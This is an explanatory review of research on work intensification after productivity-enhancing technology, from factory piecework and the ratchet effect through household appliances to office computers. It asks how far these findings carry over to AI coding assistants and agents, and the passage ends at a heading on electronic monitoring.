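# Work intensification after productivity-enhancing technology, and whether the classic findings apply to AI coding tools

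## What work intensification means and how it is measured

Work intensification is a rise over time in work intensity, the physical or mental effort people put into each hour of work. Over the past century, researchers have looked for it in factories, households and offices, mostly after a new machine or method made a task faster. AI coding tools have renewed interest in the subject. These tools include AI coding assistants, which suggest or write code while the developer directs each step, and coding agents, which carry out multi-step programming tasks with little direction.

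A tool that halves the time per task often does not halve a person's workload (the total amount of work to do in a given period). The saved time may become leisure, but it may also go into doing more tasks or finishing them better. Work may also fill the pauses in which people used to rest.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A developer who feels busier since the tool arrived may be describing any of four changes. The simplest is spending more time at work in the day or week. Green (1999), in *It's Been a Hard Day's Night*, called this "extensive effort" and distinguished it from "intensive effort", the effort people make during those hours. Either can change without the other. Average hours in Britain hardly changed between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, while work effort rose.

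Work intensifies when people put more effort into each hour. Green, Davies and colleagues, in *Is the Job Quality Gender Gap Narrowing?*, define intensity as the rate of physical or mental input to tasks during the working day. The World Economic Forum (2023) also includes the number of tasks a person handles at once or in sequence, and the "porosity" of the day, meaning the breaks between tasks. For example, a developer who used to stretch while a test suite ran, but now reads an agent's output in those minutes, works more intensely without working longer hours.

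Job scope widens when people take on kinds of work that someone else used to do, or that nobody did. In a survey of 349 technical workers, the research organisation METR (2026) gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, and it may matter little to the project. METR suspects that people do many such extras only because AI has made them quick.

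Performance standards are the amount, speed or quality of work that people treat as normal for a job. Some definitions of work intensity include them. For example, *Mental Health in the Working World*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health (BAuA), treats work intensity as a demand for quantity, quality and speed. It is better to separate demand from effort here, because a team with a better tool may meet a higher standard without trying harder.

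For the same reason, higher output is poor evidence of intensification. Green writes an organisation's output as

Q = f(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, γ), with qᵢ = g(sᵢ, eᵢ)

where qᵢ is the performance of worker i, γ is the efficiency of the organisation, and sᵢ and eᵢ are the worker's skill and effort. Output can rise because people became more skilled, because management improved or because everyone worked harder, and only the last of these is intensification. Effort also has no natural unit. Green's way round this is to compare it with a norm, which he calls "permanent effort": the amount a person can keep up without damage to physical or mental health. What researchers can hope to measure is the ratio of actual effort to that norm.

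### An accounting identity for the saved time

A simple identity shows where the saved time can go:

hours = tasks × (making time + checking time)

Making time is the average time it takes to produce the work for one task. Checking time is the time the developer then spends reading, testing and correcting what the tool produced. Suppose a developer does twenty tasks a week at two hours each, all counted as making time. A tool then cuts making time to 1.2 hours per task and adds 0.2 hours of checking.

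| Case | Tasks | Making time (hours) | Checking time (hours) | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 20 | 2.0 | 0 | 40 |
| Tool, same tasks | 20 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 28 |
| Tool, more tasks | 30 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 42 |
| Tool, same tasks, higher standard | 20 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 40 |

With the number of tasks unchanged, the developer gains twelve hours. That gain disappears if the developer takes on about 28.6 tasks a week (40 divided by 1.4), a rise of 43%. At thirty tasks, the developer works two hours longer than before, even though the tool saves 30% of the time on every task. In the last row, the number of tasks stays the same, but each comes with more tests and documentation, which brings the week back to forty hours. METR (2026) noted a similar change in a February report on its trials with open-source developers, some of whom wrote different amounts of documentation and tests when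 they had AI.

Time spent checking work deserves as much attention as time spent producing it. At twenty tasks a week, every extra six minutes of checking per task adds two hours of work. If checking took 0.8 hours per task, the tool would save no time.

The example generously assumes that the tool speeds up the whole week. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects surveys that put active coding at roughly 11–16% of a developer's working time, or 4.4 to 6.4 hours of a forty-hour week. Cutting that time by 40% frees 1.8 to 2.6 hours, before subtracting any time spent checking. The share depends heavily on how coding is defined, and passes 60% in a survey that also counts debugging and refactoring (reorganising existing code). Agents do much of that additional work too, so the low figures probably understate how much of the week a current tool can affect.

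The identity has no separate term for intensity. Two forty-hour weeks can differ greatly in how tiring they are, for instance if judging unfamiliar code takes more concentration than writing it. Extra effort can also shorten making time. If a developer finishes each task sooner by hurrying, an observer who sees only the shorter times will credit the tool.

### Measuring effort and hours

Surveys are the main source of data on work effort. The intensity index in Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, which Green and Davies use, combines answers to three questions, on the pace of work, the pressure of deadlines and whether the job requires hard work. The 2024 round used 2,824 face-to-face interviews, with a response rate of 32%. According to Green, psychologists have found in experiments that answers to careful questions of this sort track objective measures of physical and mental effort fairly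 well. His main worry is that if everyone speeds up and people's idea of a normal pace changes too, they may report no change.

The way a question is asked also affects the results. People asked whether they work harder than five years ago may forget past strain and remember their work as easier than it was. Green therefore prefers to ask new samples the same questions at intervals. Even then, respondents may confuse working harder with working longer, and different questions can show opposite trends. Green, Felstead and colleagues found in *Work Intensity in Britain* that between 2012 and 2017 more people had jobs that required very high speed, but people chose to put in less effort beyond what their jobs required.

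A single survey is also weak evidence on what causes work intensity. *Working Still Harder* (Green, Felstead and colleagues, 2022) estimated the determinants of intensity from pooled survey rounds, then again by following the same combinations of occupation and industry over time. The comparison suggested that the pooled estimates were biased by fixed features of occupations and industries that the survey does not record. Similarly, a single survey could link AI use to intense work because developers' jobs were already intense before they had AI.

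The best instrument for measuring hours is probably the time diary. In the American Time Use Survey, an interviewer takes each respondent through the previous day, activity by activity, until the total reaches 24 hours. According to IZA World of Labor's *The importance and challenges of measuring work hours*, the short recall period reduces memory error, and the fixed total makes it harder to overreport work and underreport activities such as watching television.

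Researchers disagree about how far people's ordinary estimates of their working hours differ from time diaries. Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *The overestimated workweek revisited*, reported that people overstate their hours by 5–10%. Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, re-examined the American part of that work and found errors in its main table; in one place the published averages implied a negative share of men in the sample. They calculated that people asked for their "usual" weekly hours overstated them by up to 3.7 hours, whereas reports of hours actually worked in a particular week were about 0.9 hours below the diaries for comparable weeks. Frazis and Stewart's analysis is the stronger of the two, and it implies that a study that asks AI users for their usual hours is subject to the larger error.

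Diaries record how long people worked but little about how hard they worked. American respondents each describe only one day and are not asked about AI. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025), which links AI exposure to longer workdays, therefore assigns exposure by occupation, based on the overlap between task descriptions and AI patents. Its main sample also excludes the technology sector, so the result bears on software developers only indirectly.

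The span of a workday, from first activity to last, differs from the hours worked within it. A developer who sends a first message at eight in the morning and a last one at ten at night has a span of fourteen hours but may have worked seven. The "workweek grid" that Robinson, Chenu and Alvarez (2002) describe in *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* partly addresses this by recording when people are at work. The paper reports that fewer than a third of French workers kept a regular nine-to-five schedule. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) asked 5,512 Korean workers for both their total weekly hours and their actual working hours, excluding breaks and idle time. With both numbers, a researcher can tell a shorter day from an equally long day with more rest in it.

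### Logs, observation and trials

Activity logs don't rely on people's memory. They can cover very large groups (one analysis of code repositories included 88,022 people) and follow them for years. But the activity they record can be hard to interpret. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used typed characters as a proxy for productivity and found that the monthly count grew by 587 characters among AI users and 75 among non-users. More typing could mean more output, more effort or more rework. Users and non-users may also have differed before the tool was introduced, and such a difference, known as selection, is easy to mistake for the tool's effect. Counts of finished code have also become harder to interpret because agents now submit changes themselves. In February 2026, METR cited an existing estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the largest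 code-hosting site. A repository log records those changes under a person's project but doesn't show whether anyone put effort into them.

Direct observation captures much of what logs miss, such as waiting, interruptions and the order of tasks. However, it is hard to do at scale, and the observer's presence can affect how people work. In Britain, work-study engineers once timed factory workers against standard times, and researchers combined the results into an index called the Percentage Utilisation of Labour. Green accepts the criticism that the engineers were under pressure themselves, that workers informally resisted them, and that changes in work organisation altered what the index measured.

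Randomised trials are the strongest tool for isolating cause. In METR's trials, developers list their tasks in advance, a random draw decides whether they may use AI on each one, and they record the time. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers had forecast a 24% time saving and still believed afterwards that they had saved 20%. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about present ones. The gap of about forty percentage points between the developers' later estimate and the measured result is harder to dismiss. It also fits a wider pattern. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found that 71%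 of results based on perception were positive, against 55% of those based on objective measures.

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, had an unexpected selection problem. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten returning developers and 4% less among new recruits, though both intervals include zero. But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. Randomising the tasks that enter a trial does not correct for those left out. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate. Some participants also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

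A trial of this design is also limited for studying intensification because it estimates the time per task, the bracketed term in the identity, but not how many tasks people take on afterwards. Additional tasks may use up the time saved.

### When an older finding applies to AI coding tools

Most research on work intensification predates AI coding tools, and it is easy to claim that a software team resembles a spinning mill. An older finding applies to AI coding tools if its causes are present in software work, researchers observe the pattern it predicts, and the evidence rules out rival explanations.

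The ratchet effect occurs when good results now raise the target later, which gives workers a reason to hold back. It requires a manager who can see output and has the power to raise the target. Where it occurs, targets should go up after output does, and people who have found a faster method should keep quiet about it. If managers of developers can neither see individual output nor set individual targets, the finding does not apply, even if the developers feel pressed. If the conditions are met but nobody has yet looked for the pattern, there is reason to expect a ratchet but no direct evidence of one.

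Ruling out other causes is the hardest part of attributing work intensification to a tool. Layoffs, for example, can raise workloads without any new technology. When a team of ten loses two people and keeps its backlog, the workload of everyone left rises by a quarter. Jiang and colleagues checked for this and concluded that staff cuts probably do not explain the longer days they found. Their check does not settle the question for developers, given the sector they excluded and the technology layoffs that came after their data end in 2023.

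Selection is another serious possible explanation for longer hours among AI users. In the Korean survey, workers were 2.3 percentage points more likely to use generative AI for each additional ten hours they worked per week, and more motivated workers were also more likely to use it. A simple comparison would therefore find AI users working longer even if the tools had no effect on hours.

Novelty can bias the evidence in either direction, because people may use a new tool enthusiastically for a few months or lose time learning it. In the Korean study, 36% of users reported that their output had fallen, and many of them attributed this to inexperience. Only repeated measurement over a long period can distinguish a temporary change from a lasting one. Of the 45 studies that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, 34 measured their participants once and six followed them over the long term.

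## Factory quotas and household machines, 1900–1980

The ratchet effect is clearest in the history of piecework, where factories paid workers for each item they finished. To set the rate, a manager typically divided the day's wage he meant to pay by the number of items he considered normal for a day. If the wage was $4 and a normal day's output was 40 items, the rate was 10 cents per item.

Suppose a machinist builds a clamp that lets him make 60 items a day instead of 40 with no more effort, and his pay rises from $4 to $6. The manager concludes that the rate was too generous and cuts it to about 6.7 cents an item, so that 60 items earn $4. The firm gets 50% more output for the same wage, and the machinist gets nothing for his clamp. A machinist who went from 40 items to 50 by hurrying is worse off, because after a cut to 8 cents he has to hurry every day to earn his old wage. A manager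 who only counts finished items can't tell these two cases apart.

A firm can cut rates without acting in bad faith. When it installs new equipment, neither side knows how much a normal day should produce, and it is reasonable to learn from the early results. But workers who expect this have a reason to keep those results low. Hwang (2018), in *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, modelled a manager who starts with a rough belief about achievable output and revises it after seeing what a worker produces. The vaguer the initial belief, the more weight the manager puts on those results, and the more effort the worker holds back. If the model is right, workers should hold back most in the months after a new machine arrives.

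### Output restriction on the shop floor

Output restriction means workers deliberately produce less than they could, usually to keep a target from being raised or a pay rate from being cut. Engineers complained about it long before economists had a theory of it. Frederick Taylor, who promoted the timing and redesign of factory jobs, wrote in 1911 that a worker whose pay rate had been cut two or three times after he worked harder would become determined to prevent another cut.

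Mathewson (1931), in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, studied plants where no union could have enforced a limit. He took factory jobs, talked to workers and managers, and collected more than 200 instances of restriction from about 100 establishments. Workers often held back because they feared a rate cut. Some also feared that finishing the available work would bring layoffs, which gave them a reason to go slowly even if the rate never changed. Mathewson's cases are good evidence that restriction was widespread and did not depend on unions, but they can't be used to estimate what share of workers took part or how much output the plants lost.

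*Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) draws on a daily record that the sociologist Donald Roy kept while operating a drill in a machine shop for most of a year in 1944–45. The shop paid him by the piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. His fellow operators held to an informal ceiling of about $1.25 an hour, or $10 for an eight-hour shift, because they expected management to cut the rate on any job that paid better. An operator who could make $2 an hour on an easy job would reach the ceiling after five hours and could idle for the other three. In this shop, some of the time that workers saved became leisure, but they had to take it at the machine and hide it.

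Operators also held back on jobs with tight rates, for a different reason. An operator whose best effort would have earned 80 cents an hour was guaranteed 85 cents anyway, so he gained nothing by trying. Roy called this "goldbricking". As a result, his own hourly earnings bunched at two levels, one near or below the guarantee and the other near the ceiling. Only the ceiling is good evidence of a ratchet effect, since goldbricking could occur even if management had promised never to change a rate.

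Roy's account is strong because he observed restriction directly, "day in and day out". But it describes one shop in wartime and leaves open whether management would have cut the rates. The answer hardly mattered to the operators' behaviour, because they acted on what they expected.

### What a moving target does to a bonus

The economist Martin Weitzman put the problem into a formula in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). The standard example was the Soviet factory, where planners raised the next target after a manager met or beat the current one. Let T be this year's target and y this year's output. The next target is

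T(next) = T + λ(y − T)

where λ is the fraction of the surplus that planners add to the target. The manager receives a bonus of b for every unit above the target, and discounts future money at a rate r a year.

One more unit of output earns b now. It also raises next year's target by λ units, which costs the manager bλ in lost bonus. After that the increase fades, because each new target keeps only a share (1 − λ) of the old one. The extra target is λ(1 − λ) units in the second year, λ(1 − λ)² in the third, and so on. Discounted to the present, the total cost is

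bλ/(1 + r) + bλ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + bλ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + … = b × λ/(r + λ)

Subtracting this cost from b leaves the true value of the extra unit:

b × r/(r + λ)

With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.6, or one-sixth of b, so a nominal bonus of $1 is worth about 17 cents. Although planners add only half of the surplus to the target at a time, the successive increases of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to one whole unit, so the manager eventually gives back the entire dollar. The bonus is still worth 17 cents because the manager receives the dollar before having to give it back.

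The result is sensitive to how often targets change and how long people expect to live with them:

| Situation | λ | r per period | Share of the bonus that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revision, half the surplus | 0.5 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Yearly revision, a tenth of the surplus | 0.1 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Monthly revision, half the surplus | 0.5 | 0.008 | 2% |
| Yearly revision, half the surplus, 30% chance of leaving each year | 0.5 | 0.57 (effective) | 53% |

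In the last row, the chance of leaving counts as extra discounting, assuming that a worker who leaves no longer faces the higher target. In this model, frequent target revisions badly weaken the incentive, and high turnover protects it.

The formula assumes that the manager knows the rule, expects it to last and can foresee its consequences several years ahead. It also assumes that targets fall as readily as they rise. Hwang cites a 2002 study by Leone and Rock in which company budgets adjusted asymmetrically, as increases in earnings tended to become permanent. Where targets are slow to come down, the manager loses more by producing an extra unit than the formula implies.

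### Tests in laboratories and firms

Restriction of output is hard to measure in real workplaces because researchers rarely know how much people could have produced, but laboratory experiments can avoid this problem. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval had participants act as firms and workers over more than one period, with the firms unable to see how able a worker was. Without competition, able workers often restricted their output to avoid harder terms later. The effect nearly vanished with competition, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. A plausible explanation is that workers who reveal high ability can move to a firm that pays for it when firms compete for them, while hiding ability risks losing the job when several workers want it.

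Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Output Restriction and the Ratchet Effect*, used a real task and a piece rate. They found strong evidence that workers restricted their output when later pay terms depended on each person's own output, and much less when the terms depended on a group's output. One person who slows down has little effect on a group average and bears the whole loss of pay. The restriction returned once workers could talk to each other. Roy's operators had individual rates and plenty of opportunity to talk.

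The field evidence is more divided. Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, ran an experiment with a tree-planting company that sets its piece rate by the difficulty of the ground. On some terrain the company committed to a rate. On similar terrain it announced a trial rate and told the planters it would raise the rate if, after a few days, they averaged less than the planters on the first terrain. Productivity was 20% to 40% lower without the commitment. The reduction was smaller when planters had less time left to benefit from a higher rate, as expected from the formula.

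Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, found almost no evidence that workers in a large warehouse held back effort to keep their future targets low. The firm paid a bonus based on each worker's speed relative to a target rate. In the first experiment, with 1,294 new workers, one randomly assigned half had a ratchet, meaning that a worker's current speed affected later target rates. A model of fully rational workers predicted that the ratchet would reduce effort by at least 5.5%. The measured reduction was a statistically insignificant 0.1%, and only 0.5% among those with the most time to learn or the strongest reason to hold back. These workers did care about money, as effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm first added bonuses with fixed targets to the hourly wage.

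Abeler and colleagues think the complexity of the scheme hid the ratchet from workers. To test this, they gave warehouse workers an online task with either a similarly complicated scheme or a simpler one. When asked about the best strategy, 19% of workers with the complicated scheme mentioned the effect on later targets, compared with 44% of those with the simple one. Workers with the simple scheme also held back more. Under both schemes, workers who scored low on a test of the tendency to reflect before answering were less likely to notice the ratchet.

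This probably explains much of the contrast with the tree planters, whom the company had told directly that low output would bring a higher rate. Roy's operators did not have to calculate anything either, because their coworkers would soon warn a newcomer who threatened to exceed the ceiling. Talk among workers is not always enough, though. A second warehouse experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, allowed for social pressure and learning from others, but effort fell by only 1.0%.

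Research on managers gives another reason not to treat rising targets as proof of a ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found strong evidence that firms raised targets after good performance. But managers who had done well also tended to find their next target easier, when a ratchet that punished them should have made it feel harder. One explanation is that their firms took back only part of the gain. Hwang, however, cites a study of retail stores by Bouwens and Kroos in which managers with good sales in the first three quarters slackened in the fourth and then easily met the next year's target. Both results can be true, since firms differ in how much of a good year they build into the next target.

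### Housework with better machines

*Time Spent in Housework*, published by the sociologist Joann Vanek in Scientific American in 1974, found that full-time housewives spent no less time on housework after machines such as the washing machine spread, even though no employer set a quota that would use up the time saved. They did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. Time spent on laundry rose, as families owned more clothes and washed them more often. Women with paid jobs did much less housework than full-time housewives.

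In *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, Cowan (1976) used articles and advertisements in American women's magazines to trace how middle-class housework changed, mainly in the 1920s. About a quarter of American homes had electricity in 1917, and four-fifths had it by 1930. In a 1929 survey of 100 Ford employees, 98 had an electric iron and 49 had a washing machine.

These early washing machines saved more effort than time, because the housewife had to start and stop the machine, add the soap and put the clothes through the wringer by hand. Even the saving in effort is uncertain. Cowan noted that the hardest part of washday was lifting and hauling the wet clothes, which the machine did not do, and that washing more clothes would cancel some of the benefit. A housewife with a machine, hot water and an electric iron also no longer had any reason to keep the laundry to one day a week.

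Other improvements removed some chores and created new ones. Modern plumbing meant nobody had to carry water or heat it on the stove, but it came with a bathroom that someone had to keep spotless. The gas stove saved work more clearly, since nobody had to carry coal or ashes, and a writer in the *Ladies' Home Journal* estimated that it halved the work of cleaning the kitchen.

In her 1983 book, *More Work for Mother*, Cowan described how, before industrialisation, men chopped wood and ground grain, while children and servants carried water and helped with the washing. Stoves, commercial flour and piped water relieved these people first. The wife was left with the remaining work, along with new and more elaborate cooking and cleaning. Kirkus Reviews summed up the thesis at the time as "less work for father, more work for mother". By 1950, in Cowan's account, a middle-class housewife alone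 could provide the health and cleanliness that had taken a staff of three or four a century earlier.

Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, revisited a survey of 60 Pennsylvania families from 1912–14. The housewives estimated that they did 56 hours of housework a week, while hired help and other family members did another 46. The families were better off than average and had more children, so the 46 hours are not typical. But if a home like these lost that help, its total labour could fall by almost half without any reduction in the housewife's own hours.

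The 102-hour figure also led to a long-running error. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott had estimated that housewives' work fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966, and other economists repeated his estimate. Ramey found that Lebergott had used the Pennsylvania study's total for the whole household instead of the housewife's own hours. His other source was a set of assumptions by the activist Charlotte Gilman, who had not conducted a study.

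Ramey's own estimates use time diaries from thousands of housewives, adjusted to be more representative of the country. Housewives' hours fell by about six a week between 1900 and 1965, but changes in education and in the number and age of children could account for the whole decline. The machines may therefore have contributed little to it, even though electricity, running water and appliances spread mostly between 1900 and 1950.

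Among all women of working age, including those with jobs, housework also fell by six hours a week up to 1965. It fell by another twelve hours by 2005, with nine of those hours gone by 1975. Men's housework rose by 13 hours over the century. Across the whole population, including children and older people, average housework rose by about two hours. Ramey warns that the early figures for groups other than housewives rest on far fewer studies, and that small differences in classification could shift an estimate by a couple of hours.

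These results support Vanek's finding on housewives up to the 1960s but not the broader claim that women's housework never fell. In *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in Invention & Technology, Cowan still put the average housewife at 50 to 60 hours of housework a week half a century after the early studies. Women with full-time jobs were an exception, as they cut down their housework. As more women took such jobs, the average for all women could fall even if a typical housewife's hours did not.

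Ramey also argues that economists should not have found the lack of a decline in housework paradoxical. In her model, a household combines appliances and its own time to produce things such as meals and clean clothes. When appliances get cheaper, the effect on the balance between housework and paid work depends on how easily appliances can replace time, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, people move hours from housework to paid work. If it equals one, the balance does not change, and if it is below one, housework increases relative to paid work. We therefore can't predict much from a machine's speed alone about whether people will do less housework.

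### Higher standards or a misleading comparison

Rising standards are the usual explanation for the missing free time, but machines may not have caused the rise. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whose argument Ramey summarises, points to the spread of knowledge about health. In the first half of the century, many housewives learned that clean houses and nutritious meals could protect their families from disease, which would have given them good reason to clean more even with the old equipment. Machines also made the higher standards easier to meet, so we can't separate their effect from that of the new knowledge by looking at hours alone.

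Childcare is a later example of time moving to another task. *Time for the family* (Gershuny, 1997) reported that the time parents spent looking after children had doubled since 1961. Mothers with full-time jobs spent more time on it in 1995 than mothers without jobs had in 1961. Parents may have chosen some of this extra childcare for pleasure once they had the time, so not all of it should count as an added burden.

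The longest dispute is over whether appliances save time at all. Gershuny and John Robinson had argued against Vanek that routine housework fell significantly between 1965 and 1985, and credited domestic technology. In *Appliances and their impact*, Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) objected that both sides had used the passage of time as a proxy for appliance ownership, without knowing which households owned the machines. Using the 1997 Australian time-use survey, which recorded both housework and appliances, they found that owning appliances rarely reduced women's unpaid working time and was sometimes associated with more of it.

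Gershuny (2004) replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* that this mistook differences between households for the effect of the machines. A family with four children has more laundry than a couple and is also more likely to buy a dryer, which is another case of selection. Dryer owners would then do more laundry than other people even if the dryer saved each of them an hour a week.

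Gershuny's objection is strong against the claim that appliances create work, but weaker against the more modest finding that large savings are hard to detect, which also fits Ramey's long series. But historical trends are also confounded, because women's employment, family size and ideas about men's share of the housework changed in the same decades. A convincing test would give machines to some households at random and follow their time use for years. Without one, the best-supported conclusion is that appliances reduced the time and effort of particular chores, while housewives' total hours changed little before 1965.

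### When each mechanism can operate

A ratchet effect requires a manager who can see output and raise the target. Workers must also expect to stay long enough for the higher target to hurt them, have few better offers elsewhere, and understand how their current speed will affect later terms. If workers don't meet these conditions, targets may well rise, but there is little reason to expect workers to hold back. A credible promise to keep the rate unchanged removes the problem, but is hardest to make when a new machine has just changed what everyone can produce.

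The household mechanism depends on shared norms of cleanliness and care and on unpaid time. It needs no overseer or count of output. A family that hired a laundress by the hour would notice the cost of changing the sheets twice as often. When the housewife did the washing, the extra work took her free time, which nobody billed for. Convention also gave the work to her, so she could not easily pass on the extra tasks.

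The two mechanisms have different observable effects. Under a ratchet, people keep output near an agreed level and hide their spare time, as Roy's operators did and as some developers may do with time saved by AI. When household standards rise instead, the saved time goes into visible extra output, such as cleaner clothes or more elaborate meals, and no spare time is left.

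## Office computers and automated control rooms, 1979–2006

Roy's machine operators kept some control over their pace by hiding their spare time, and housewives could at least decide when to do the washing. Office computers put this control at risk. A clerk with a terminal could finish each transaction faster, but an employer could also use the system to assign tasks and log how long each one took. Researchers who studied these offices therefore looked closely at autonomy, a worker's control over which tasks to do, how, when and at what pace.

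### Why autonomy matters for strain

Robert Karasek, an American researcher on work and health, set out the best-known theory in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979). By demands he meant mainly the amount of work and the time pressure. Decision latitude is roughly autonomy, although his measure also covered the use of skill. Karasek argued that strain depends on the combination. Someone with too much to do who can reorder the tasks or choose a quicker method has a way to deal with the pressure. Someone with the same workload and no say over it can only endure it. This demand–control model sorts jobs into four types:

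| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | High strain | Active |
| Low demands | Passive | Low strain |

Karasek expected people in active jobs to learn and people in passive jobs to lose skills. He tested his prediction about strain on national surveys of working men in Sweden and the United States, and found that exhaustion and depression were more common among men whose jobs had heavy demands and little latitude. He concluded that employers could reduce strain by giving workers more latitude, without cutting the demands that output might depend on. The surveys are weaker evidence about cause, because each man described both his job and his symptoms, and a depressed man may describe an ordinary job as hectic and rigid.

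The longest dispute about the model is whether autonomy makes demands less harmful or is simply good for people whatever their workload. With D for demands and A for autonomy, the two versions fit in one equation:

strain = k + bD − aA − cDA

If c is zero, autonomy lowers strain by the same amount in every job. If c is positive, autonomy also acts as a buffer, so each extra unit of demand adds less strain for workers with more autonomy. Suppose b is 0.5 and demands rise by four points. With c at zero, everyone's strain rises by 2 points. With c at 0.05, strain rises by 1.6 points for a worker whose autonomy is 2, but by only 0.4 for a worker whose autonomy is 8.

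Most of the evidence favours the version of the model without a buffer. *The Job Demand-Control (-Support) Model and Psychological Well-Being* (Van der Doef and Maes, 1999) reviewed 63 samples and found considerable support for the claim that high-strain jobs are the worst for well-being, but less consistent support for buffering. *Ten Years On* (Häusser and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 83 later studies. When the sample was large enough, demands and autonomy almost always had separate effects on general well-being, but the evidence for a buffer was very weak. Both reviews suggest that a buffer is more likely to appear when the autonomy matches the demand. For instance, freedom to choose one's methods may do little to ease the strain of a tight deadline.

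Karasek's advice holds in both versions, since more autonomy lowers strain in each. But an employer can't safely assume that a heavier workload won't harm people who have a lot of autonomy.

### A faster system for claims staff

The clearest office example of saved time turning into more work comes from the US Social Security Administration. Turner (1984), in *Computer Mediated Work*, surveyed 620 claims representatives in 48 offices in New York and New Jersey, who interviewed members of the public, helped them apply for benefits and certified awards for payment. All the representatives used the same central records, but about half reached them through an old teletype network and half through screen terminals with a direct connection.

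The teletype was awful. A representative could wait anywhere from ten minutes to eight hours for a reply, had to send the whole request again after a typing error, and lost about a quarter of all messages. One would expect the people with terminals to be happier. Turner found the opposite:

| Average | Teletype | Screen terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for access (minutes) | 250.5 | 3.5 |
| Interviews per day | 4.86 | 6.87 |
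| Length of interview (minutes) | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| Mental strain score | 1.76 | 2.69 |
| Job satisfaction score | 3.57 | 2.90 |
| Claims denied | 34.5% | 41.2% |

Multiplying the number of interviews by their length gives about 437 minutes a day with the teletype and 439 with the terminal. If the terminal users had held only 4.86 interviews, they would have needed about 310 minutes, so the faster system could have freed roughly two hours a day. Those two hours went into two more interviews. (The totals look too high for people who also reported spending a quarter of their time on desk work, so they are better for comparing the groups than as a record of anyone's day.)

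The saved time disappeared so completely because there were always more clients waiting. Managers told Turner that they set each office's staffing by the number of clients it served, and that there was meant to be a queue at all times. After the terminals arrived, some offices also introduced a rapid interview procedure.

The work intensified through the loss of pauses. The extra interviews were tiring even though total contact time was the same, because each new client meant another start, another decision and another chance of an unusual case. Turner thought that struggling with the teletype had served as a filler, or even a distraction, between the emotionally demanding parts of the job.

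Management may instead have put the terminals in offices with more difficult clients. Turner considered this much less likely but could not rule it out. Two offices had both systems and should have allowed a fairer comparison, but they had fewer than 20 representatives between them, and the differences in workload and well-being were not significant. Because nearly every office had only one system, the survey is closer to a comparison of 48 offices than of 620 independent people. The link between the faster system and strain is therefore less certain than the sample size suggests.

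Representatives who reported more discretion also reported more strain, with a correlation of 0.22, which fits poorly with Karasek's model. The questions on discretion covered scheduling tasks, organizing them and influencing policy. Turner suggested that some staff still lacked the discretion to end an interview, which may have been the kind they needed most.

### Which office jobs got worse

A second study suggests that the effects depend on the type of job. *Computer Mediated Work* (Turner, 1985) compared 1,282 mortgage loan clerks with 131 investment officers in 78 American savings banks. Clerks who used computer systems more intensively were more productive, but faced heavier demands and depended more on other people to get their work done. Among the investment officers, computer use was unrelated to productivity or job demands.

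The clerks followed set procedures, whereas the officers had more freedom to decide how to work and probably whether to use the system at all. Turner pointed out that people with a choice can stop using a system that makes their work worse, so those who remain will look content. A small effect could also easily have gone unnoticed in the smaller sample of officers, because a simple correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant among 131 people, compared with about 0.06 among 1,282.

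Earlier findings had been just as mixed. In 1960 Mann and Williams reported on more than 850 employees of a large utility, where computers had brought more rules and less control over pace. Clerks, for example, could no longer hold work over from one day to the next. Most later studies found a faster pace and a heavier workload, but their findings on skill conflicted, and one found that satisfaction had risen. Turner reviewed this literature and counted about as many positive as negative results on any particular feature of work.

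*Computerization, productivity, and quality of work-life* (Kraut, Dumais and Koch, 1989) examined how a computerised record system affected the working lives of customer service representatives at a large utility. A later review of the field, *Key Controversies About Computerization and White Collar Worklife* (Kling and Dunlop, 1992), cites the study as a case in which the work became simpler. Simpler work doesn't necessarily mean an easier day. It is an improvement for a representative who had struggled with the old records, but it may also make the job duller, and if simpler calls are shorter, there is time for more of them.

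Who controlled the change also seems to have mattered. Lepore, Kling and colleagues (1989), in *Implementing Desktop Computing, Infrastructure, and Quality of Worklife*, surveyed 357 people in 38 work groups that used desktop computers heavily. Senior managers or technical departments had chosen the equipment for some groups, while members of others had persuaded management to let them buy their own and had added to it gradually. Working life improved most in groups that had led their own computerisation and also had adequate training, supplies and advice.

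This fits Karasek's emphasis on autonomy, but selection could explain part of it. Lepore and colleagues expected people with influence over their computers to have influence over other parts of their work too, so such groups may have had better jobs before they bought any computers.

### Electronic monitoring

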